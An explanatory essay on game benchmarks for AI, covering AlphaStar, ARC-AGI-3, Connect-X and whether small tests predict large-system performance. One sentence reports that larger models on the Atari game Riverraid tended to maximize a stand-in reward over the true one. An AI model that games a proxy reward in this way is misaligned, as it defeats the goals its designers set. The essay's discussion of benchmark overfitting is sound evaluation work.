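# Why AI is tested on small game benchmarks, and what such tests can say about large systems such as AlphaStar

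## Benchmarks, competitions and milestone challenges

Researchers were designing programs to play games before the field was called artificial intelligence. Togelius (2016) recounts in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* that Alan Turing worked out chess moves from his own algorithm with pen and paper because no computer existed to run it. A few later programs became famous by beating strong human players at unsimplified games. IBM's Deep Blue did so at chess in 1997, followed by two programs from Google's research company DeepMind, AlphaGo at Go in 2016 and AlphaStar at the video game StarCraft II in 2019.

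Most testing in the field happens on a far smaller scale than the full game of StarCraft II that AlphaStar played. In March 2026, more than six years after AlphaStar played that game better than almost everybody, *Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) presented a new test for StarCraft II programs. In it, five soldiers meet three, five or eight enemy soldiers on a map with two bridges. The program has nothing to build and no resources to collect, and no part of the map is hidden.

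Researchers test AI on small games partly because large ones take so much training. Panda and colleagues cite an estimate of more than a trillion steps of play for a system like AlphaStar, while they trained each of their own agents for 10 million. That difference gives researchers a reason to hope that small tests are informative, but it isn't evidence that they are. In *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, Volz and Naujoks (2020) gave another reason to use small tests, which is that detailed knowledge of algorithms on small problems helps people break down large ones. The strength of that reason depends first on the kind of test, because researchers use small benchmarks and matches against champions to find out different things.

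### StarCraft II and AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game, so its two players act at the same time instead of taking turns. Each picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. Players send workers to gather resources, use them to make buildings and soldiers, and try to destroy what the opponent has built. They see only the parts of the map near their own units, so much of the skill is in scouting and guessing. In a game of about ten minutes, an agent takes thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, according to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

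AlphaStar uses a separate neural network for each race. DeepMind trained each network first to imitate human games and then by having many versions of it compete. In 2019 AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official server, and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

### Some basic terms

An *agent* is a program that observes a game and chooses actions in it. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with many numbers that are adjusted during training. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, writes a policy as π: X → Δ(A), where X is the set of possible game states, A is the set of actions, and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over A. In rock-paper-scissors,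 playing each option with probability one third is a policy.

A chess program uses *search* to look ahead. It simulates moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move with the best outcome it can force. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces this design from a 1952 paper by Turing to Deep Blue.

*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error: the agent plays, receives rewards, and shifts its policy towards whatever brought more of them. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of

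Σ γᵗ R(xₜ, aₜ),

where R(xₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state xₜ at step t, and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a win worth one point that lies ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 now.

In *self-play* an agent trains against itself or its own earlier versions, as IBM's backgammon program TD-Gammon did in 1992. A known weakness of the method is that the agent can cycle through strategies without making progress. DeepMind's 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock is followed by one that favours paper, then one that favours scissors, and then one that favours rock again.

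An *Elo rating* measures a player's strength based on wins and losses. If two players have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)), so a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of about 64%, and a lead of 200 gives about 76%. Because the formula uses only the difference between ratings, a rating of 1,500 is meaningful only relative to the other players in the pool. StarCraft II has its own version, the match-making rating (MMR).

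In an *ablation*, researchers remove or replace one component of a system and measure the change in performance. When Vinyals and colleagues removed all human game data from a reduced version of AlphaStar's training, the agent's Elo rating fell from 1,540 to 149. On the same scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent is rated 418.

### The Dagstuhl working group

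In December 2019, less than two months after DeepMind published the AlphaStar result, a group of game AI researchers spent a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. One evening Tom Schaul of DeepMind, who had worked on AlphaStar, explained it in detail. Seven people formed a working group on how to evaluate game-playing agents: Vanessa Volz, Yngvi Björnsson, Michael Buro, Raluca Gaina, Günter Rudolph, Nathan Sturtevant and Georgios Yannakakis. Liu, Schaul and colleagues edited the record of the meeting, *Artificial and Computational Intelligence in Games*.

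They complained that, despite many competitions and celebrated matches, researchers could still say little in general about the strengths and weaknesses of any given algorithm. Each event evaluated agents in its own way, so results from different events could not be compared. The group listed what to report under four dimensions. The first is the objective, such as winning or playing believably. The second is the constraints on the agent, such as how much computation it uses and how much human knowledge its makers built in. The third is the problem itself, including the interface to the game and the number of different settings in the test. The fourth is scientific method, meaning reproducibility and a hypothesis to check.

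The group's report used the term "milestone-benchmarks" and gave chess and StarCraft II as examples. In the paper that followed in 2020, Volz and a new co-author, Boris Naujoks of TH Cologne, distinguished milestones from benchmarks.

### Three definitions

Volz and Naujoks define a *benchmark* as a set of test cases that pose different artificial challenges, ideally of every type that the algorithm will meet in its intended use. A benchmark doesn't need a winner. It is meant to show how an algorithm behaves across different problems, and they appeal to the "no free lunch" principle, roughly that no algorithm is best on all of them. Two-Bridge fits this definition well. Its nine configurations combine three ratios of forces with three arrangements of starting places. A team can win either by killing the enemy or by reaching a beacon, so every game ends in a combat win, a beacon win, a combat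 loss or a timeout. Two agents with the same win rate may have quite different records if one runs for the beacon and the other fights.

A *competition* needs a winner, so its organisers must decide beforehand what counts as winning. Volz and Naujoks reviewed all the competitions at the 2019 IEEE Conference on Games and found that most used the in-game score. They worry that any such criterion favours some approaches and encourages entrants to overfit, which means tuning a program to the test until its success no longer carries over to anything else. Togelius, who has helped to run many of these events, describes this happening in a car-racing contest. In the first years, the leading entries used neural networks evolved to keep the car on the track. Later, most of the best entries did this with simple hand-written rules and used learning only to memorise the track's shape. The driving improved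 every year, but Togelius concedes that we learn very little about intelligence in general from that improvement.

A *milestone challenge* is a single problem in a single environment under stated constraints, and people take it up to find out whether the thing can be done at all. One success can be enough. *JEV-Star* (2026) reports two full-game wins by an agent that plans with the language model GPT-6, both against the strongest StarCraft II opponent that ships with the game and does not cheat. Two games are far too few for estimating a win rate, as the paper acknowledges, but they do establish that such an agent can win at that level. (It lost its one game against the next opponent up, which sees more of the map than the rules allow.)

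### Hard cases

The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, is a software package that lets agents play more than a hundred Atari 2600 games. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, still describe it as the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning. It is a set of varied test cases, but Volz and Naujoks also mention it among the competitions, as one that ranks agents by generality. Much research does treat it as a leaderboard, averaging an agent's scores over many games to see whether it beats earlier agents. Castro objects that this rewards performance at the expense of understanding, and shows that the resulting rankings are fragile. When Castro compared two well-known algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, on different subsets of the games, their ranking could change dramatically. Whether an episode ends when the player loses one life also has a large effect, and popular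 software libraries have different defaults for this setting. How well agents appear to perform also depends on the human standard used. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes agents whose average score is more than 100 times a human baseline, although no agent averaged even 80% of the human world records.

The terms "benchmark", "competition" and "milestone challenge" describe what people do with a test, and the same software can fall under more than one. Delfosse and colleagues use rebuilt Atari games as a benchmark in the full sense. They train agents on the ordinary versions, then change something, such as the position of the ladders in *Kangaroo*, to find out what the agents had been relying on.

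On this view, the common claim that Atari is "saturated" applies mainly to the leaderboard. Castro argues that the collection is still useful for finding out why algorithms behave as they do, and this seems right as long as algorithms still perform differently on the test cases. In SMAC, a popular set of small StarCraft II battles, many algorithms now win nearly every game in most scenarios, as Panda and colleagues point out. Researchers learn little from the scores in those scenarios, even if they break them down carefully.

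Competition software is also used as a benchmark. Togelius reports that every year many papers use it to test new methods outside any contest. This is easy with single-player games, which need no opponent. Researchers also need not follow the competition's rules. For example, the General Video Game AI competition, in which agents play games that their makers have never seen, gives agents 40 milliseconds for each decision, but a researcher working alone can allow 400 and see what changes.

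A competition takes more work to turn into a benchmark when the entrants play each other. StarSkirmish, a test in which language models have one hour to write a program that plays the original StarCraft, made this change within three weeks. In the first version, which McPheeters (2026) describes in *StarSkirmish Bench*, 62 programs all played one another and received Elo ratings from the whole set of games. These ratings depend on the field because strength in such games is often non-transitive (A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A). A program that is weak against early attacks, for example, will rate lower in a field full of early attackers. For the second version, described in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (2026), McPheeters dropped the Elo ratings, had every program play the same 13 opponents, ten of them competitive bots written by people, and scored each program by its win rate. A newcomer's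 score no longer depends on who else entered, and nobody has to replay old games to place it. This meets one of the main demands Volz and Naujoks make of a benchmark, that two algorithms be comparable from results obtained independently. The test still has little variety, since it uses only three maps and every game is Protoss against Protoss.

A public ladder such as Battle.net is harder to classify. It is a competition, because its players compete for rank under a fixed rule, but it never closes. DeepMind used it for a milestone, to show that an agent could reach Grandmaster in the full game. Whether it could also serve as a benchmark is less clear. Vinyals and colleagues broke the results down by the opponent's race, which addresses a question about behaviour, but they warned that the data for each pairing were limited. AlphaStar's final version played only 30 games as each race, starting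 from the rating an earlier version had earned, and the server's matchmaking chose the maps and opponents. The final ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. Like all such ratings, they are relative to the people who were playing at the time.

The players on the ladder have changed since AlphaStar was rated, and so has the game. In June 2026 its developers were still revising a surprise update, while fans asked for the old number of workers back (Koselke, 2026, *StarCraft 2 devs take another swing...*). A new agent that matched AlphaStar's rating of 6,275 on today's ladder would have faced different opponents under different rules, so nobody could tell from the ratings whether it was as strong as AlphaStar.

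## Why researchers test AI on games

StarCraft II comes with built-in computer opponents at ten levels of difficulty. Their strategies are narrow and easy to exploit, but they are a consistent baseline because they play the same way in every laboratory. The players on a public ladder change from year to year, but researchers can preserve the same computer opponents by keeping an old copy of the game.

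The paper *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) lists six advantages of games for comparing algorithms. Games have a clear measure of success, and they produce a rich stream of observations for a neural network to learn from. People other than the researcher designed them to be difficult. They run the same way everywhere, so researchers can easily share exactly the same problem. Some have many keen human players. Because games are simulations, researchers can control them precisely and run them in huge numbers.

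### What games offer

A game of StarCraft II ends in a win, a loss or a tie, which the 2017 paper scores as 1, −1 and 0. Nobody has to judge how well the agent did, as they would with an essay or a conversation. But the agent gets this one number after thousands of actions, so it is hard to learn which of them mattered. The software released with the paper therefore also gives a running score that counts resources, upgrades, units and buildings. This score is easier to learn from, but an agent could raise it for a long time by mining and building without ever attacking. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, researchers from Caltech and Berkeley found a similar problem with the Atari game *Riverraid*, where larger versions of their model were more likely to maximize a stand-in reward instead of the true one.

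Games also allow exact repetition. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, with small random variations in such things as weapon speed. Fixing the seed of the random number generator removes or reduces these, so a researcher can run the same battle again with one thing changed. For Vinyals and colleagues, the Atari collection is the best-known example of what this makes possible, because researchers can compare scores across publications. (That holds only if everybody uses the same settings, and Castro's example of the lost lives shows that they often don't.)

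Togelius started a PhD on robots that would learn from their mistakes, but turned to games because they were faster and cheaper. Each robot would have had to attempt a task thousands of times, at perhaps a few minutes per attempt, so even a simple experiment would have taken days. In that time the batteries would run down, the motors would warm up and change the robot's behaviour, and usually something would break. Many video games run far faster than real time and never wear out. While training for the team game Dota 2, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 180 years of games every day for weeks, which no robot could do. Training on games can still be expensive. VentureBeat cites a reported $35 million for training the latest version of AlphaGo.

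The remaining two advantages apply better to famous games than to small benchmarks. Blizzard designed StarCraft II to challenge people, so nobody can suspect an AI researcher of having made it easy for a favourite algorithm. But DeepMind and Blizzard built the mini-games in the 2017 software specifically for research, and Panda and colleagues designed Two-Bridge themselves. Design choices such as using five soldiers and no hidden map affect how hard a test is. StarCraft also has many skilled players. In 2017 even amateurs could beat the best StarCraft programs, so researchers could measure progress against increasingly skilled people, from amateurs up to professionals. Small benchmarks such as Two-Bridge have no population of skilled players, so anyone who wants a human baseline on a new one has to recruit people and measure them.

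A game's difficulty for people can also be a misleading guide to its difficulty for AI. Noam Brown, then a researcher at Meta, told VentureBeat that the shooting game Counter-Strike looks very hard on paper because it involves teamwork, hidden information and long-term planning. But bots have beaten people at it since the 1990s, because fast reflexes and accurate aim are enough to do quite well.

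### Racing fruit flies

Chess had most of these advantages long before video games did. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon argued that chess suits computers because it reduces to states, actions and rewards, yet takes reasoning to play well. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists learned much of what they know about heredity from Drosophila, a fruit fly that is cheap to keep and breeds quickly, and they expected their findings to hold for other animals too.

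John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, came to think that the field had misused chess, its equivalent of the fruit fly in genetics. In *AI as Sport*, a 1997 review in *Science*, he blamed the fixation on winning tournaments. He compared computer chess to what genetics might have become if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

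The historian Nathan Ensmenger took the comparison further in *Is Chess the Drosophila of Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). The choice of a laboratory animal affects which questions scientists ask, and Ensmenger argues that the choice of chess affected AI research in the same way, particularly in the 1970s. Programs that searched deeper won more games, so researchers put more effort into search and less into how people play well while considering only a few moves. Deep Blue, which evaluated 200 million positions per second, came out of this tradition. Togelius concludes from its success that if a fairly simple program can play chess better than any human, playing chess well doesn't require general intelligence.

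McCarthy's complaint, however, is about how researchers used chess, and choosing a game didn't force them to use it that way. Geneticists learned from flies by breeding them under controlled conditions and looking at the offspring. An ablation is a similar experiment, and it can be informative even if the agent loses every game. Organisers can also discourage tuning for one game. In the General Video Game AI competition, they use ten unseen games in each round, then turn those games into training material and make new ones. McCarthy's complaint still fully applies to a project that produces a stronger player without explaining why it is stronger.

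### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, made a more fundamental objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined general intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Suppose two programs play a game equally well, but one needed ten million practice games and the other needed a hundred. Chollet would call the second far more intelligent, though both are equally skilled. A score in a familiar game measures only skill, which a developer with enough money can buy with training.

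In remarks quoted by VentureBeat, Chollet attributed the famous matches to public relations. He said researchers already knew that a program could reach superhuman level at a game if they could generate enough training situations and had a sufficiently powerful network, so showing it again taught them nothing.

OpenAI Five was skilled at Dota 2 but not very general. It defeated a professional team and won 99.4% of its public games online, but it had mastered only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days ordinary players found strategies that beat it reliably. AlphaStar's makers had to train a separate network for each of the three races in StarCraft II. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, treat strong play in one game and transfer to another as separate achievements. They also warn against confusing a general training method with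 a general player. The learning program DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with one training configuration, but it learned a separate network for each.

This objection applies less to research on learning methods than to claims about finished players. A researcher can give several algorithms the same amount of practice, as Panda and colleagues did with their 10 million steps, and compare how well each one performs. This is a crude measure of efficiency, but the right kind. Unfamiliar games get closer to what Chollet wants. Togelius starts from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as roughly an agent's average performance over all possible problems. Nobody can test an agent on all of them, so the best available substitute is a varied sample that the agent's designer hasn't seen. Chollet's own remedy was ARC, a game-like set of visual puzzles that each have a different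 rule.

### Games and the world

Other critics object that games are too unlike the real world. Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce, told VentureBeat that game-playing systems had not created value outside their games, and that games, unlike the real world, supply practically unlimited training data. Luca Weihs of the Allen Institute for AI called games a valuable sandbox but a flawed benchmark, because they are abstract and relatively simple. Weihs said the best game-playing systems struggle in new environments and with unfamiliar problems that take a long time to solve.

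Defenders of testing AI on games point to methods and skills that have carried over to other uses. The same article reports that researchers used Go-Explore, a method developed on Atari games, to improve the training of a robotic arm, and that a Finnish group transferred skills learned in the shooting game *Doom* to a real robot. Search methods that find a path through a game level also plan routes in navigation systems. These examples show that what works in a game can also work outside it, but they don't show how often this happens, because failed transfers are rarely reported. Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia, which sells hardware to gamers, valued games for having clear rules and objectives that the real world lacks. This difference makes experiments easier to run, but it also makes it harder to draw conclusions about the real world from their results.

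Brown thought a game's value as a test depends on whether playing it well takes something machines find hard, such as communication or fast adaptation. This seems the most useful answer, because it gives researchers something to check before they choose a test. Fruit flies were similarly useful for studying humans, despite looking nothing like them, because both had the mechanism under study.

In 2022 an OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company hadn't been using games as benchmarks "as much anymore" and was shifting to other areas, including language.

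### Why games returned for language models

The language models that OpenAI and others went on to build created two testing problems, and games help with both.

One problem is memorisation, because a language model learns from a large share of the public internet, which may include the test questions or others very like them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), from the organisation that Chollet co-founded to run the ARC tests, gives an example involving the older ARC puzzles, which are grids of coloured squares stored as numbers in the test files. The foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 without telling it the name of the test or which number stood for which colour, but the model's written reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the correct code. The foundation concluded that the model had probably seen plenty of ARC data in training. Keeping the answers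 secret doesn't completely solve this, because a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them.

Newly invented games can't be in a model's training data, and they can be simple. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 121 two-player board games, all variants of noughts and crosses and most of them previously unpublished. They asked models to judge, before any play, how fair and how fun each game would be. GPT-5 came closer than people did to the mathematically correct outcomes on the 78 games for which the researchers could estimate them.

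The second problem is that questions with a single answer cannot measure planning, exploration, or working out what the goal is, as a member of the ARC team explained in an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. In a game, each action changes what the player can do next, and early mistakes affect later play.

Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things, has become a popular setting for long tasks of this kind. Kradle, the maker of KradleBench, offers software for building Minecraft agents and says it uses the game because it is open-ended. Its version has more than 2,000 blocks and items, and developers can set any objective. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) chose a goal that many human players have, killing the Ender Dragon. Four copies of Google's model each controlled one character. They had to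 make tools, open a portal to another dimension, collect rare items there, find an underground stronghold and destroy ten crystals that heal the dragon. Working without assigned roles, they wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

This was a single run at the Easy setting, so it is more a milestone than a benchmark. It also addresses only one of the two problems. The world was new, but a language model can draw on many years of writing about how to beat Minecraft. The same is true of chess, which language models now play against each other in Google's Kaggle Game Arena. The makers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to combine long play with real unfamiliarity.

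### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games invented by the foundation's studio. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys or flowers. To check that two games were different enough, they tried to write one program that solved both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, they considered the games too similar. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder, and deliberately different in kind from the public ones.

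Scoring follows Chollet's definition, since it rewards players for learning a game in few moves. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent needs *a* actions, the agent's score for that level is

(h / a)²,

with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes four times as many gets about 6%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third.

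When ARC Prize (2026) launched the test on 25 March, it gave the scores as 100% for humans and 0.26% for the leading AI models. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. So people can solve every game, but a typical person doesn't solve all of them. The AI figure may understate the models' ability, because the official test stops an agent at about five times the human number of actions. An agent that cleared the first level of every five-level game just inside that limit would score 4% on one fifteenth of the test, or 0.27% overall.

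The gap lasted less than six months. The scores below are the launch figure for Claude Opus 4.6 and later figures from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
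| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Part of the rise depends on the *harness*, the software that gives a language model information about the game, stores its memory and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The near-perfect GPT-6 entry in the table evidently comes from this second harness. The standard harness is closer to the launch conditions, and even 62.7% is a very large increase since March.

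By the test's measure, Astra also learned the games efficiently. With OpenAI's memory features, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected efficiency to remain a difference between people and machines, and acknowledged that it hadn't. But the measure counts only moves within the game, not the model's reasoning between moves or anything it learned before it saw the first grid. People were still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

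ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real-world situations. OpenAI included the 99.9% score in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The best models now score close to the maximum, but the test still distinguishes between other models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first set of ARC puzzles and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.55% on the games.

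ARC-AGI-3 also showed that a system can be tuned to do well on one game without getting better at others. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around a few of the public games. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The people who built the harness had supplied much of the skill, and it didn't carry over, so the foundation keeps such entries off its official leaderboard.

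### AI GameStore

A fixed set of games, even a secret one, eventually stops being a useful test. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose to keep making new ones. They sampled 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and the games shop Steam, kept popular ones that people could play for a few minutes, and had a language model write simplified versions of 100 of them. Human testers played each version and asked for corrections until it worked. Each new game took about half an hour to make on average. The team published 10% of the games and kept the rest private.

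For comparison, 106 people each played ten of the games, for two minutes per game. Seven language models from 2025 got the same two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while the model chose its next actions. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. This score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores for each game together instead of adding them, so failures lower it sharply. Because a complete failure counts as 1%, a model that matched the median player on 65 games and made no progress on the other 35 would score only 20%. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40% of the games and reached perhaps 10 to 30% of the human level on most of the others. They did worst on games that call for memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves.

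The 8.5% comes from models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are older than those that scored under 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched, so it is a poor guide to what models can do in December 2026. The games are also more familiar than those in ARC-AGI-3. Ying and colleagues wanted them to resemble the originals, and people who compared the two versions rated their mechanics as very similar. A model can't have memorised the new versions, but its training data may well have included advice on how to play the old ones.

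## The argument that understanding small problems helps with large ones

Testing on small games is convenient and takes few resources, but that doesn't explain why anyone interested in StarCraft II should care about the results. Volz and Naujoks raise this problem. They concede that benchmark problems are usually smaller than real ones and that greater size brings new difficulties, then ask, "Why benchmark with simplified artificial functions at all?"

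They argue briefly that understanding algorithms and challenges in detail, even on small problems, can help people "divide and conquer" larger ones. Complex problems rarely have a single end-to-end solution, so it helps to know the available building blocks and make educated guesses about how they could work together. Their example is AlphaStar, which has many components.

### Four premises

The answer rests on four premises:

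1. Researchers can study small problems in detail, because they can afford to test many variations.
2. Large problems contain challenges that small problems share.
3. People usually build solutions to large problems out of components.
4. Knowing the components helps people make educated guesses about how to combine them.

The premise about cost is the safest. Volz and Naujoks note that researchers often can't test variations thoroughly in a complex game such as StarCraft II, where the only strong program they knew of in 2020 needed enormous computing resources. By Panda and colleagues' figures, the practice used to train one system like AlphaStar would be enough to train 100,000 of their small agents. Volz and Naujoks think cost may also deter game companies from adopting new methods. Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations, did well in research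 competitions for a decade but had much less influence on commercial games, possibly in part because studios with tight budgets won't pay to learn a method until its benefits are clear.

Showing that small and large problems share challenges is harder. Volz and Naujoks suggest choosing an ability, such as working memory, and finding several tasks that have only this ability in common. If an algorithm does badly on all of them, poor memory is the likely reason. But they acknowledge that games don't correspond exactly to abilities. If part of a map is hidden, for example, a player can remember what was there and predict what is there now, make plans that work whatever is there, or react fast when something appears. All of these may work equally well on a small map, but a player who relies on fast reactions might do much worse on a large one, and the small test would not have shown this.

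The premise about components is plausible for AlphaStar, though its makers trained most of those components together. But "divide and conquer" refers to dividing a problem, while "building blocks" are parts of a solution. StarCraft II divides into tasks such as gathering resources, scouting and fighting. A learning agent has parts such as a memory and a rule for choosing practice opponents, each of which can affect every task. A mini-game about fighting tests the whole agent on part of the game. A researcher who wants to know what the memory contributes has to vary the memory, not just divide the game into smaller tasks.

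The argument is also incomplete, because a component that helps on a small problem might do nothing on a large one, even if the two share a challenge. Volz and Naujoks need some of the benefit to carry over, and only experiments can establish how much does. How much they need depends on what they want to conclude.

### Helpful or sufficient

Volz and Naujoks accept that benchmarks help people build and choose large systems. However, they write that benchmarks don't meet all the requirements for evaluating an agent thoroughly, and that researchers should therefore continue with competitions and milestone challenges. They also warn against accepting or rejecting papers based on a benchmark score alone, which they expect would produce many small modifications with equally small gains.

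An invented example shows how much the two conclusions differ. A team has 100 ideas for improving a large agent. Ten would work, but the team doesn't know which, and it can test only ten at full scale. If it picks ten at random, it will find one good idea on average. Now suppose it first tries all 100 on a small benchmark, where 60% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones do well. Six good ideas and 18 bad ones pass. If the team picks its ten at random from these 24, it will find 2.5 good ideas on average.

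This is a poor benchmark, since three quarters of the ideas that pass are bad and four of the ten good ideas fail. It is too unreliable to give a final verdict, but it still makes the team two and a half times as successful. Volz and Naujoks suggest a similar use when they propose benchmarks for finding "promising modifications to test on the full scale". The benefit disappears if good and bad ideas pass at the same rate, so even this modest conclusion requires results on the small benchmark to carry over to the full-scale system to some extent.

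### Connect-X

Volz and Naujoks illustrate the danger of small problems with Connect-X, a version of Connect Four on the data science site Kaggle. Two players take turns dropping discs into upright columns, where each disc falls to the lowest free cell. The first to get X of their discs in a row, in any direction, wins. In ordinary Connect Four, X is 4. The code of one high-ranked entry, *ConnectX*, shows that the number of columns, the number of rows and X are all settings, so researchers can make the game larger or smaller.

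On a small board, an agent can play perfectly by exhaustive search. It follows every line of play to the end and then works backwards. A position is a win if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. Any other unfinished position is a draw. (If X is 2, nobody needs a computer. The first player wins with the second disc, because the opponent can't block every neighbouring cell.)

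The number of positions grows very fast with the size of the board. The counts below, for X = 4, come from Markus Böck's *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025). The results of perfect play come from John Tromp's *John's Connect Four Playground*.

| Columns × rows | Possible positions | Result of perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 161,029 | Draw |
| 5 × 5 | 69,763,700 | Draw |
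| 6 × 6 | 69,173,028,785 | Second player wins |
| 7 × 6 | 4,531,985,219,092 | First player wins |
| 7 × 7 | 161,965,120,344,045 | Draw |

Going from a 4 × 4 board to 5 × 5 multiplies the number of positions by about 430, and going from 6 × 6 to 7 × 7 multiplies it by more than 2,300. At one byte per position, a complete list of results would take 161 kilobytes for the smallest board in the table and 162 terabytes for the largest. Volz and Naujoks comment that the type of problem hasn't changed but the challenges have. An agent can examine every position on a 4 × 4 board, but on a large board it has to decide which ones to ignore. An agent that has only played on small boards has never had to do this.

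Facts about small boards are also a poor guide to play on larger ones. Someone who knew only the results for 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 would probably expect a draw on 6 × 6. Good opening moves also change with board size. On the standard 7 × 6 board the first player wins by starting in the central column, but Tromp found that on boards six columns wide the winning first moves are never in the central columns.

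Knowledge of the algorithm has been more useful. To solve Connect Four, Böck revisited a method that the computer scientists Stefan Edelkamp and Peter Kissmann had used on the 6 × 6 board. It stores whole sets of positions as compact diagrams of yes-or-no variables. Edelkamp and Kissmann had proved that these diagrams grow exponentially with the board's shorter side when the board is described in the natural way, with two variables per cell and one for whose turn it is. The 7 × 6 board needs 85 variables under that description, and Böck used one that needs 50. On a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, the computation ran out of memory with the older description but produced a full solution in 47 hours with Böck's.

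This supports the modest conclusion. Researchers can compare descriptions in minutes on small boards, and they learn more from a proof about growth than from any single score. The compact description performs poorly when there are many rows, so they would need to vary the board's shape as well as its size. It also hasn't removed the limit on exhaustive search, but only raised it for this method by one column, from 6 × 6 to 7 × 6.

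### Dividing and combining

Merge sort is a standard example of a "divide and conquer" algorithm in computer science. To sort 1,024 numbers, it repeatedly halves the list until each piece has one number, then merges the pieces in pairs. Merging two sorted lists is easy because the smallest remaining number is always at the front of one of them, so the program compares the two front numbers and takes the smaller. The ten rounds of merging each take fewer than 1,024 comparisons, so the whole sort takes fewer than 10,240. Comparing every number with every other would take 523,776.

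Merge sort works because merging any two sorted lists gives the right result, however they were sorted. Game AI researchers have no such combining step. If one group finds a better memory and another a better way to explore, no known procedure is guaranteed to turn the two into a better StarCraft II player. Volz and Naujoks promise only "educated guesses" about this. They also note that small changes to an agent often change its behaviour significantly, because both the agent and the game are complex. They give this as a reason to test changes on benchmarks, but it is equally a reason to distrust guesses about how changes will combine.

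In 1962, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described the conditions under which people can study the parts of a system separately. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions inside each part. One of his examples is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will be about equally warm after a few hours, but the rooms will take days to reach the same temperature.

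Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles *i* and *j* per degree of temperature difference. In a square table of these rates, with the cubicles grouped by room, the large numbers form blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below some small ε. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through their average temperatures. This means that someone studying one room in detail can represent each of the others by a single temperature.

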